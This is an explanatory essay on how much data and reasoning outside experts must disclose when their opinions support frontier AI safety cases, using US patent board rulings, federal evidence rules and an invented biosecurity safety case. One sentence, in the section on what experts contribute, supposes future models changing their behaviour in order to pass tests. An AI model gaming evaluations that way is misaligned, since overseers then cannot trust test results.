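# Disclosure requirements for expert evidence supporting AI safety cases submitted to regulators

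## Where expert evidence enters an AI safety case

Disclosure requirements for expert evidence are rules about how much of the facts, data and reasoning behind an opinion an expert must show, and to whom. Courts, patent tribunals and auditors have long worked with such rules. The question of how much to disclose now also arises with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because the companies that build these models support their safety claims with the opinions of outside experts, such as auditors, biologists, security specialists and firms that test for dangerous abilities. An outside expert may hand over the data behind a conclusion, or may sign a short statement and withhold the data. There can be good reason to withhold it, since a full account of a weapons-related test could help somebody build a weapon.

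A developer gathers such statements in a safety case. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) explains how the idea could apply to frontier models. It defines a safety case as a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Readers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A safety case has four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, for instance that users reach the model only through the developer's servers. The argument explains why the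 objective is met, and the evidence supports the argument.

### What developers file today

In some industries a regulator must approve the safety case before an operator gets its licence. Buhl and colleagues give nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways as examples. For frontier AI, submitting safety cases to regulators is still partly a future prospect. Most current AI laws require a framework, a report or an audit from developers, but not a full safety case.

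A safety framework is a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing risk, whereas a safety case concerns one system and, as Buhl and colleagues point out, must also explain why following the framework avoids unacceptable risk. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, works at the framework level. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk practices, with disclosure of the evidence behind them, and giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company's practices line up with SB 53 and the EU's code of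 practice for general-purpose AI, is also company-wide, and its processes apply to whole classes of model.

Proposals go further but still do not require a safety case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. According to the summary, the bill includes tests for serious risks, published safety plans, public reports on new models and regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Safety cases exist in frontier AI mainly because developers have chosen to write them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety frameworks, and outside reviewers have examined one that Google DeepMind wrote. The disclosure problem exists even without a law requiring safety cases, because an expert's unexplained conclusion is as hard to check in a public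 report or an audit as in a safety case.

### A small case, taken apart

Engineers often break a safety case down into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, an argument as the rule that connects the claim to its support, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result. The following small case takes that form, and the case, its developer and its experts are all invented.

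The main claim is that the model, offered through the developer's servers with its current safeguards, does not create an unacceptable risk that a novice will build a biological weapon.

1. The plausible danger is a novice who gets past a known set of practical obstacles with the model's help. *Evidence: the opinion of a panel of biologists.*
2. The model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon. *Evidence: a letter from a biosecurity firm.*
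3. The firm tested the version that the developer will release, and the developer followed its own testing procedure. *Evidence: an auditor's signed statement.*

The argument is the step from the three sub-claims to the main claim: if these are the obstacles that matter, the model does not help with them, and the tests used the right model, then the risk is acceptable. Someone could accept all three sub-claims and still dispute that step, for example because the case does not address a trained biologist with bad intentions.

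The two-page letter behind the second sub-claim is the running example from here on. In it, the firm gives its credentials, reports that it ran a trial with people who had no laboratory training, and concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon. The firm withholds the tasks, the participants' scores and the exclusions (the people or results it left out of the analysis).

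A hypothetical trial shows how much the two pages can leave out. Suppose 20 novices worked with the model and 20 with only a search engine, and five in the model group and two in the search group completed the hardest task. The model group's success rate would be two and a half times as high. But Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.41, well above the customary 0.05 threshold, so the firm could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. Now suppose the firm also excluded two of the five who succeeded with the model after learning that they had taken a biology course. The success rates would then be three in 18 (17%) and two in 20 (10%). A regulator with only the two pages could not distinguish this trial from one with 500 participants in each group and no difference between them. The regulator also could not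 tell whether the tasks were too hard for anyone to complete, however much help they had.

### What the experts contribute

All three sub-claims rest on experts, who do a different job in each.

The biosecurity firm reports the result of a test it ran. Buhl and colleagues list several items of this type in their sketch of a safety case, including a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weak points) and an evaluation report that contains the method, results and evaluation script. A reviewer can use the script to rerun the evaluation, but can't rerun the biosecurity trial from the letter. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to reproduce a selection of the evidence and to judge how relevant and strong each item is.

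The panel of biologists supplies judgement because no experiment will show which people would attempt an attack, or where most of them would fail. Developers therefore turn to surveys, interviews and structured consultation, especially when choosing the capability thresholds that a model must stay below. The data behind a judgement differ from those of a trial and consist of who took part, what they were asked, which assumptions they made and how far they disagreed. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers some of this by including the method, the experts' names and the results in the record of an expert consultation.

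AI safety cases probably rely more on expert judgement than safety cases in older fields do. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard observes that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and make decisions opaquely, which makes hazards very difficult to analyse and limits what testing can achieve in practice. Lee and colleagues add that evaluators often have no stable ground truth to measure against, so they compare the system with an existing one or use proxies such as expert consensus. Buhl and colleagues also expect test results to become somewhat weaker evidence, because future models may change their behaviour in order to pass.

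Finally, the auditor attests that a developer did what it promised. Such statements belong with the records of plans, policies and processes that Buhl and colleagues count as evidence. But a safety case must be about outcomes, and a developer's use of state-of-the-art techniques does not establish an outcome. The auditor's statement can be accurate and the model still dangerous if the testing procedure was poor.

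The letter mixes these contributions, as real documents do. In one sentence, the firm reports how many participants finished a task, which is a measurement, and whether the difference between two groups amounts to "meaningful" help, which is a judgement about how much extra danger is tolerable. The letter also concerns the model, while the main claim concerns the model together with its safeguards and users. Specialists in safety engineering insist on the wider view. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole system as what must be assured, and Lee and colleagues note that prompts, connected tools and users' workflows can change the risk materially. A trial of the bare model would not cover a later version with access to laboratory software.

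### When a letter stands in for an argument

The sharpest criticism of the frontier AI literature on safety cases comes from that same engineering tradition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contends that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. One of its examples is a published template on cyberattacks, which attaches evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. A developer would make the same mistake by citing the biosecurity letter to support the claim "the model gives novices no meaningful help" without explaining why the performance of one group of volunteers, on one set of tasks, is evidence about novices in general.

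Some safety-case notations require that explanation to be written down. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case about a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, the case records warrants, which state what each step depends on, and defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. For the biosecurity letter, a warrant might be "the participants resemble the novices of sub-claim 1", and a defeater might be "the tasks were too hard for anyone". A reviewer can write both without seeing any data, but needs the tasks and the scores to rule out the defeater.

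Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They recommend that developers begin the case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system, so that safety rests on careful decisions throughout and not only on tests before release. As a criticism of Buhl and colleagues, this is partly a matter of emphasis, because Buhl and colleagues also call the safety case a living document and describe how to maintain it across the system's life. But if regulators took Feakins and colleagues' advice, they would depend more on expert attestation, because few outsiders are present when a developer chooses its training data, and somebody would have to vouch for the records of that choice.

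### Four questions about the same letter

A critic who calls the biosecurity letter unacceptable could have any of four complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

Evidence is admissible if a decision-maker may consider it. Admissibility matters most in a court with a jury, where a judge can keep an expert's opinion from the people who will decide. It matters less when an official reviews a filing, because the official has usually read the expert's opinion before anyone could object to it.

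Weight is how much the evidence should influence the decision-maker once it has been considered. A regulator can accept the letter into the file and still treat the second sub-claim as almost unsupported. Under the US patent office's trial rules, expert testimony that does not disclose its underlying facts or data is entitled to little or no weight.

Another question is who may see the basis of the conclusion: the regulator, an opposing expert or the general public. A detail that is harmless to show the regulator may be dangerous to publish. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to contain proprietary and sensitive material. They want a review body that can receive and store it securely, and suggest that developers consider sharing redacted versions more widely. A firm that says its data are too dangerous to publish has therefore answered a demand for publication, but has not explained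 why it should keep the tasks from a regulator with secure storage and cleared staff.

An expert's independence depends on their ties to the developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's draft bill lets a lab pay its evaluators as long as the payment does not affect their independence. That condition does not affect whether anyone can check the evaluator's work. A firm that depends on the developer's fees can still disclose every score, and independence does not prevent a firm from running a weak trial in good faith.

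### A reader without an opponent

If the letter were submitted in a lawsuit instead, the other side would want the opinion to fail and would have the means to attack it. Its lawyers could demand the material behind the opinion, question the expert under oath and call an expert of their own. If the firm had excluded its two most successful novices, that would probably come out in cross-examination, even if the judge or jury did not know to ask about it.

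A regulator often has no separate reviewer for a safety case. The developer selects the experts and writes the argument, and the official who reads it may also make the decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that developers have better information and more expertise than the agencies that would oversee them. They conclude from other industries that safety cases can suffer badly from error and confirmation bias unless a capable body reviews them, ideally one with time for an in-depth review, access to the model and powers to gather information. Starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe helps in principle, because the developer must then fill any gap in the evidence. But it helps only if the reader notices the gap, which is easy to miss in a confident two-page letter.

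One substitute for the missing opponent is a "risk case", a document in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous and which the regulator reads alongside the developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest it as a way to reduce confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the method's inventors meant it to replace safety cases. Their objection has force against replacing safety cases, but is weaker against Buhl and colleagues' proposal to use both. Either way, whoever wrote the risk case against the biosecurity letter would need to see the tasks, the scores and the exclusions.

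## The patent rule on expert testimony without underlying data

The rule that would leave the biosecurity letter with little or no weight comes from the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Much of the Board's work is reviewing patents that the office has already granted. In the most common procedure, inter partes review, a company that wants a patent cancelled files a petition arguing that older patents or publications, known as prior art, had already disclosed the invention or made it obvious. The dispute is over the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing.

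Three administrative patent judges first decide whether to institute a review, which means opening a full trial. They may institute one only if the petitioner shows a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim. After a trial, they issue a final written decision, which the loser can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Nobody can appeal the decision whether to institute, so a denial is usually final.

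The judges need experts because they must decide how a "person of ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary practitioner with average knowledge of the field, would have understood the old document at the time. A former judge of the Board, writing for the law firm McGuireWoods in 2025, reports that parties present expert testimony in almost all cases. They file it as a declaration, a signed statement made under penalty of perjury, and the Board rarely hears a witness live. The judges therefore assess most experts from written statements, much as a regulator would assess the biosecurity firm.

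### Opinions and tests

Under paragraph (a) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 42.65 Expert testimony; tests and data* (2021), an expert's opinion deserves "little or no weight" if the testimony leaves out the facts or data behind it. The testimony stays in the file, and the judges may still give it slight weight. The drafters chose a milder sanction for missing data than for testimony about US patent law, which the same paragraph makes inadmissible.

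Paragraph (b) deals with technical tests. A party that relies on a test, or on data from one, must file an affidavit that explains:

1. why the party is using the test or the data;
2. how the tester ran the test and produced the data;
3. how the data lead to the value that the party reports;
4. what specialists in the field think of the test;
5. anything else the Board needs in order to evaluate the test and its data.

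Under paragraph (a), an expert may withhold the underlying data, but the testimony then loses weight, which hurts the party that hired the expert. Paragraph (b) imposes a duty to disclose. It sets no penalty of its own, but section 42.61 of the Board's rules makes evidence inadmissible if a party did not take or file it as the rules require. A party that files bare test results therefore risks having them excluded. The biosecurity letter would have trouble under both paragraphs, since the firm reports a trial and then draws an opinion from it.

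### Older than the Board

The wording comes from interferences, which were contests over who had made an invention first. The USPTO proposed new rules for these contests in *United States Patent and Trademark Office OG Notices* (2003), including section 41.158 on expert testimony. It said the section codified the standing order that its interference judges already followed, and cited *Rohm & Haas v. Brotech*, a 1997 case in which the Federal Circuit held that a fact-finder need not believe an expert's unsupported assertions. The office published the final rule in the Federal Register (2004) and again described it as current practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 41.158 Expert testimony; tests and data* (2013) has the same two paragraphs and five items as section 42.65. When the present review procedures began in 2012, the office carried the text over and added only that experts may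 not testify about patent examination practice either.

In its 2003 explanation, the office wrote that unexplained opinions "may be given little, if any, weight". This is a little softer than the rule, because it sounds as if judges may discount such opinions, whereas the rule makes the discount the normal result.

The office also said it wanted shorter rules for interferences because, in its experience, the considerable detail of the old ones had encouraged parties to comply technically instead of proving their case. A disclosure rule for AI could lead to the same problem if experts fill in every box of a long form but still leave the reader unable to check the result. The fifth item in paragraph (b) offers some protection against this because it requires the party to work out what else the judges would need.

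### Xerox and the copied paragraph

Bytemark owned a patent on an electronic ticketing system that detects fraud and blocks the account involved. One claim required the system to store, in a data record associated with the user's account, a value indicating the fraud. Xerox and its fellow petitioners relied on an older document, Terrell, in which a suspected fraudster "could be blocked from further use of the system". Terrell did not expressly mention blocking an account or storing a value in its record, so the petitioners cited paragraph 54 of a declaration by their expert, Mark Jones. He stated that a skilled person would understand blocking to require an entry in the account's data record, and would in any case find such an entry obvious.

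Paragraph 54 copied the petition word for word. The Board refused to institute a review in August 2022, and Goodwin's *Precedential Opinion Addresses Conclusory Expert Declarations* (2023) quotes the Board's complaint that Jones cited no additional evidence and gave no technical reasoning. In February 2023 the office's Director, Katherine Vidal, took up the case on her own initiative. In the USPTO's *Xerox Corp. v. Bytemark, Inc* (2023), she affirmed the refusal and made it precedential, so later panels must follow it. She objected that the declaration presented the petitioners' assertions as facts, when an expert should give facts to support them.

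Jones may well have been right. In their request for rehearing, the petitioners gave several reasons for his conclusion, including that flagging the account was the most efficient way to block a fraudster and perhaps the only one. Vidal rejected these reasons because they came too late and still had no support in Jones's own testimony. She and the Board held that he had given them no basis for judging his opinion, but neither found it false.

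### CUB Elecparts and the reason that failed

An expert can also give a bad reason for an opinion. *CUB Elecparts v. Orange Electronic*, decided in November 2024, concerned a patent on tyre pressure monitors. Each monitor stores and transmits an identification code that shows which tyre is reporting. CUB argued that an earlier patent, which referred to "manufacturing codes", had already disclosed this. According to the patent lawyers Twieg and Johnson, CUB's only support for treating the two kinds of code as equivalent was its expert, who said the wording differed because different attorneys at different law firms had written the two patents. He also testified that "checking" whether a monitor had the right code was the same as "judging" whether the code matched that of the replaced monitor.

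The Board found that the expert had mischaracterized the earlier patent and had no specific support for the second point. It gave his testimony little weight and refused to institute a review. CUB also pointed out that a Taiwanese authority had recently invalidated a counterpart of the patent, but the Board saw no reason for that to affect its analysis. A developer that cites another government's clearance of its model would face a similar question about what that government had examined.

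The Board could find the expert's mistake in *CUB* only because he had given his reason and the Board could check it against the earlier patent. If he had written only that the codes were equivalent, the Board would have discounted his opinion, as it did in *Xerox*, without learning what was wrong with it.

### Johns Manville and the substitute material

The case closest to the biosecurity trial is *Johns Manville v. Knauf Insulation*, from January 2016. Johns Manville attacked an insulation patent by arguing that the products in an older document, Gogek, must have had the claimed properties even though Gogek did not mention them. To prove it, two scientists made Gogek's material and tested it under the supervision of an expert, Dr Hireskorn. One of Gogek's examples was a heat-resistant block that contained asbestos fines. Asbestos was no longer commercially available in the United States,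 so the experimenters used Superwool 607 instead.

Hireskorn stated that the substitution "would not materially alter the physical properties" of the block or the residues that a leach test measures. According to the National Law Review, Johns Manville supplied no supporting literature, and Hireskorn gave no basis for the statement. The Board discounted the opinion and refused to institute a trial. Johns Manville had argued that the Board should not doubt an expert so early, but the judges saw no reason to make the patent owner pay for a trial on a claim without credible support.

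The experimenters had a good reason not to use asbestos, but that did not make up for their lack of evidence that the replacement behaved in the same way. Biosecurity testers also have to use substitutes. They cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless organisms or isolated laboratory tasks. Their conclusions then depend on someone's opinion that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. Under the Board's approach, the firm would have to support that opinion separately, even if it had disclosed every test score.

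### Defenders, rival experts and partial weight

The three petitions failed because of the challengers' experts, but the Board applies the same standard to patent owners' experts. McGuireWoods' former judge describes *Insta360 v. GoPro*, from January 2025, in which GoPro's expert declared that a skilled person could not have combined two older inventions because they were technically incompatible. The Board found that he merely repeated GoPro's argument, and it opened a trial. In its final decision in *Sony v. Quantum Imaging*, from December 2024, the Board preferred the patent owner's expert to Sony's, partly because Sony's expert had no textbook, technical disclosure or other independent evidence for aspects of his testimony.

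Disclosure does not settle which of two informed experts is right. In *Toyota v. American Vehicular Sciences*, a 2014 case about vehicle diagnostics summarized in the National Law Review, the Board used its discretion to credit Toyota's expert over the patent owner's.

The Board can also give weight to some parts of an expert's testimony and not others. In *Avail Medsystems v. Teladoc* (2022), an expert had advanced degrees and long experience with medical devices but lacked the experience with teleconferencing systems that the agreed definition of a skilled person required. The judges were willing to consider his account of how the devices worked, but gave no weight to his opinion on how a skilled person would have understood them. Similarly, a regulator reading the biosecurity letter could accept the firm's count of how many people finished the task without accepting its judgement that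 the help was not "meaningful".

Most of these accounts come from lawyers warning clients about mistakes, so they are a good guide to how the Board reasons but not to how often section 42.65 decides a case. They do suggest that the rule has limited power to deter even parties with lawyers and a great deal to lose. The former judge writes that parties still file unsupported declarations despite the rule and the *Xerox* precedent, and cites a February 2025 refusal, *TikTok v. NTech*, in which the expert had again repeated the petition almost verbatim.

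### When a bare opinion is enough

In *Xerox*, the Board accepted that an expert's word might be enough without supporting evidence where the missing feature is "unusually simple and the technology particularly straightforward". Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Director Designates Precedential Decision on Conclusory Expert Declarations* (2023) quotes this passage. The phrase comes from *Arendi v. Apple*, where the Federal Circuit used it in 2016 to describe an older case about bulk e-mail. The only step missing from the prior art in that case was to keep sending until enough messages had arrived.

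A party that wants the exception has to ask for it and support it. Xerox first called the technology straightforward in its rehearing request, which was too late. The office's trial practice guide has a similarly narrow exception for opinions about what everyone in a field knows. Without other evidence, such an opinion can supply a missing feature only if the feature is "evidently and indisputably" common knowledge.

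Some statements in an AI safety case will be simple enough for an expert to make without underlying data. A security specialist, for example, could say without a data set that a stolen password lets the thief log in. Whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a weapon is a much less simple question, and an expert who thinks the answer is obvious should have little difficulty explaining why.

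### Getting behind the declaration

The remaining rules on testimony and production in *37 CFR Part 42* give an opponent several ways to examine what an expert has written. Once a trial is open, the opponent may cross-examine anyone who made a declaration for the case at a deposition, which lasts up to seven hours by default. The lawyers then file the transcript. The side that relies on the expert normally pays to make them available.

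Under section 42.51, a party must hand over any exhibit that it or its expert cites, and any relevant, non-privileged information that is inconsistent with a position it has taken. To get anything more in an inter partes review, the opponent must persuade the Board that the interests of justice require it. The duty to hand over inconsistent information would matter most for the biosecurity letter. If the developer knew that the firm had excluded two successful novices, it could hardly withhold that while arguing that the model gave no help.

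The duty to produce cited exhibits does not affect an expert who cites none. Section 42.65(a) makes up for this weakness. An expert who keeps the declaration vague to avoid questions leaves the opponent less to attack, but also gives the Board less reason to believe the opinion.

A party can ask the Board to seal a confidential document and issue a protective order, which limits who may read it and how they may use it. The office's default order requires readers to sign an undertaking, and outside experts must certify that they do not compete with a party or work for a competitor. The judges see the sealed material in full. Section 42.65 has no exception for secret data, so a party with a trade secret must either disclose it under these restrictions or accept that its expert's testimony will receive less weight. The secrets in these cases are mostly commercial, so if a protective order fails,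 a company loses an advantage, which is a much smaller harm than a leak of weapons-related data. The Board's experience therefore supports controlled access to a developer's trade secrets much better than it supports controlled access to dangerous biological data.

### Patent examiners and the European Patent Office

Petitions before the Board have two opposing sides, but most patent decisions involve only an examiner and the applicant. If the examiner rejects an application, the applicant can respond with a declaration under another rule, 37 CFR 1.132, for instance with test results showing that a new compound works unexpectedly well. A regulator reviewing a developer's safety case is in a position closer to the examiner's than to the Board's. The USPTO's manual directs examiners to consider the nature of the matter to be proved, the strength of any opposing evidence, the expert's interest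 in the outcome and the factual support for the opinion. It sets no flat discount for opinions given without underlying data. An examiner gives no weight to an opinion on the ultimate legal question, but may still be persuaded by the facts behind it.

Patent examination has no opposing party, so the office relies heavily on the applicant's honesty. Applicants and their lawyers must disclose information they know is material to patentability, and a court can refuse to enforce a patent if someone deliberately deceived the office. The examiner also explains each rejection in writing, and the applicant can respond with better evidence. An AI regulator could copy the disclosure duty and the written exchange more easily than it could copy a trial.

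The European Patent Office leaves more to the judges. In decision G 2/21, of March 2023, which concerned a patent on an insecticide mixture, its Enlarged Board of Appeal held that the office may not disregard a patent owner's test data solely because they were not public before the filing date and were submitted after it. It relied on the principle of free evaluation of evidence, under which judges decide case by case what convinces them, without fixed rules about what each kind of evidence is worth. Judges can still find an unexplained opinion unconvincing, but they must reach that conclusion from the particular case. Free evaluation could be fairer to an expert whose data are unavailable for a legitimate reason, but under a fixed rule experts know beforehand what they need to write down. The practical difference is probably modest, because the phrase "little or no weight" also leaves American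 judges some discretion.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

As of the end of April 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 42.65 Expert testimony; tests and data* (2025) had the same text as in the 2021 edition. Reforms since 2021 have mostly concerned which petitions get a trial and who decides.

On 20 October 2025, the office's new Director, John Squires, took over from the judges the decision whether to institute review (Carrano, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges*). Quinn (2026), in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*, reports that panels of judges resumed deciding petitions on the merits on 16 November 2026. The Director still decides first whether to reject a petition on other grounds.

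The memorandum that made this change gives experts more reason to explain their reasoning. According to Mayer Brown's *USPTO Returns Merits-Based Institution Decisions To The PTAB* (2026), a petitioner who relies on prior art must now point to the particular passages that disclose or make obvious each element of each challenged claim. The panel will refuse a trial if the patent owner presents, or the judges themselves find, a reasonable argument, supported by "reliable, credible evidence", that the petition falls short on a substantial majority of the challenged claims. Evenly balanced evidence counts against the petitioner. If a trial opens, three different judges conduct it.

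A separate proposal of October 2025 would bar many repeated challenges to the same patent. It was still under White House review on 3 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *USPTO's PTAB Rulemaking Signals a Major Shift in IPR Practice* (2026). The proposal has an exception for extraordinary circumstances, but Finnegan, a patent law firm, notes that new expert testimony would not qualify. Part of the office's reasoning was that a patent with a 70% chance of surviving one fresh review has less than a 50% chance of surviving two (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, if the reviews are independent). A developer that chooses among assessors benefits from the same arithmetic. If each assessor independently has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that hires two has a 51% chance of obtaining at least one favourable letter, and a regulator who receives only that letter cannot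 tell that the developer hired two assessors.

### What carries over to AI

An official can apply part of the rule without a special tribunal. Someone with no training in biology could have compared Jones's paragraph 54 with the petition and seen that they were identical, and could also see that the biosecurity letter contains no scores. The refusals in *Xerox*, *CUB* and *Johns Manville* also came before any trial, so the Board discounted those experts based on the written filings, before any cross-examination.

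However, the Board's judges must by law have scientific ability, which they use to decide whether a technology is simple or an explanation makes sense. They also work from documents that everyone can read. In *CUB*, both Orange Electronic and the judges could open the earlier patent and check what it disclosed. In an AI safety case, the developer and its assessor may hold the only copies of the transcripts and scores. A rule that only discounts an unexplained opinion would leave the regulator with a justified doubt that it could not resolve unless it could also demand the data.

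The Board's practice of holding petitioners to what they filed is also a poor fit for AI safety cases. The Board does this because the patent owner deserves a fair chance to answer and the case has to end. A safety regulator has less reason to refuse a late explanation, and should usually want it, since the aim is to find out whether the model is dangerous. Developers also update their models, so an explanation that was complete when filed may no longer describe the current model a few months later.

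The effect of the discount also depends on who bears the burden of proof. At the Board the petitioner bears it, so if its expert gets no weight, the patent survives. If a developer needed approval to release a model, the same discount would keep the model off the market. But most AI laws enacted so far require no approval. Under those laws, if the regulator gives the biosecurity letter no weight, the developer can still release the model unless the regulator has some other power to act.

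At the Board, a petitioner wins a trial by showing that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable. Expert testimony that is probably right falls far short of establishing the one-in-ten-million yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. A mistaken decision by the Board either takes away somebody's patent or leaves competitors facing one that the office should not have granted, so it makes sense for the Board to treat unexplained experts on both sides alike. The consequences of error are far less even in a safety case. If a regulator dismisses an unexplained assurance that later proves correct, the developer loses time, but if it dismisses an unexplained warning that proves correct, people could die. There is a good argument for applying the patent rule strictly to experts who vouch for a model, and for treating an expert's unexplained warning as a reason to ask for the data.

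## How courts test the basis of an expert's opinion

Under the patent rule, 37 CFR 42.65, an unexplained opinion can enter the file but gets less weight. US federal courts intervene earlier. They require the expert to write down the basis of the opinion well before the trial, and the judge can keep the jury from hearing an opinion with too little basis. British and Australian judges have developed similar rules, largely through case law. One of those cases, about a ruined holiday in Turkey, depended on a single expert report that nobody had challenged. A regulator who receives the biosecurity letter is in much the same position as that court.

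### The report before the trial

Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers experts whom a party hires to testify. Each must sign a written report, and the other side must receive it at least 90 days before the trial unless the court sets a different date or the parties agree on one. The report has to contain:

1. all the opinions that the expert will give, with the basis and reasons for them;
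2. the facts or data that the expert considered;
3. any exhibits that will summarize or support the opinions;
4. the expert's qualifications, including publications from the past ten years;
5. a list of the cases in which the expert has testified over the past four years;
6. the expert's pay for the work.

The second item covers everything the expert considered, including material the report never cites. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that courts read this item broadly, and that it can include the prompts and files an expert gives to an AI tool. The biosecurity firm considered the two novices' scores before excluding them, so a Rule 26 report would have to include those scores.

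Since 2010 the rule has protected draft reports and most messages between experts and lawyers, because routine access to them had raised costs and led experts and lawyers to keep their conversations off the record. The protection does not cover messages about the expert's pay, facts or data the lawyers supplied and the expert considered, or assumptions the lawyers supplied and the expert relied on. If a developer's lawyers had told the firm to assume novices would have no laboratory software, the other side could find out. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, an expert's own notes and messages to people other than lawyers are also unprotected.

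Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that leaves out required information may not use that information, or that witness, unless the omission was substantially justified or harmless. The judge can impose other penalties in addition or instead, such as making the party pay the costs it caused or telling the jury about the omission. The judge can apply the rule without deciding whether the opinion is sound, so the two-page letter would probably fail at this stage, before any argument about the biology.

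However, Rule 26 lets a party hire consultants for a lawsuit, decide not to call them as witnesses, and keep their opinions from the other side in all but exceptional circumstances. A party can therefore consult three specialists and present only the one who agrees with it. A regulator who copied Rule 26 would not learn how many assessors an AI developer had hired.

### Daubert and Joiner

After the parties exchange reports, either side can ask the judge to exclude the other's expert. The modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on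 animal and test-tube studies, chemical comparisons, and their own unpublished reanalysis of the human data.

The lower courts excluded the families' experts because scientists in the field did not generally accept such methods. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced general acceptance as the sole test, and that the trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested that judges consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In 1999 the court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other experts who rely on technical knowledge or experience.

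A judge can hardly apply some of these factors without data. For instance, nobody can estimate the biosecurity trial's error rate from a letter that leaves out the tasks and the scores.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows that citing data is not enough to support an expert's opinion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer at 37 after working around transformer fluid contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. His experts concluded that the PCBs had contributed to his cancer, and they disclosed the studies behind that opinion. In one group of studies, infant mice given massive doses of PCBs developed a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers had declined to blame PCBs for the deaths they found, and another did not mention PCBs.

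The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It held that no rule requires a judge to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert". *Ipse dixit* is Latin for "he himself said it", and lawyers use it for a claim supported only by the speaker's word. The court added that a judge may conclude that the analytical gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

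The experts in Joiner disclosed their data, which the biosecurity firm refuses to do, but the court still excluded their testimony. A disclosure rule therefore has to cover experts' reasoning as well as their data.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, did not consider the experts' approach unscientific. They had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses a chemical, without claiming that any single study proved their point. His objection has some force for AI safety cases, which also combine many weak pieces of evidence. A reviewer who rejects each piece because it proves too little could reject a good case. But combining weak evidence involves more reasoning that needs explaining, so his objection supports a fuller account of the steps rather than a bare conclusion.

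Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets out the test. The party presenting the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The phrase "more likely than not" was added in December 2023. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had treated these requirements as matters of weight. They had let doubtful experts testify and left the jury to decide how much weight to give the testimony.

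Experts who rely on experience have to explain their reasoning too. Under an official note of 2000, which Furman quotes, they must show how their experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts. The panel of biologists in the invented safety case could meet that standard without running an experiment. They would need to say, for example, which failures they had seen among inexperienced laboratory workers and why a chatbot's advice would or would not have prevented them.

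### Borrowed facts and late disclosure

Experts rarely gather all their facts themselves. A doctor, for example, relies on a nurse's notes and a laboratory's results. Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on such material, even if it would be inadmissible on its own, provided that experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. To stop a party from using its expert to put inadmissible material before the jury, the rule lets that party disclose it only if its value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

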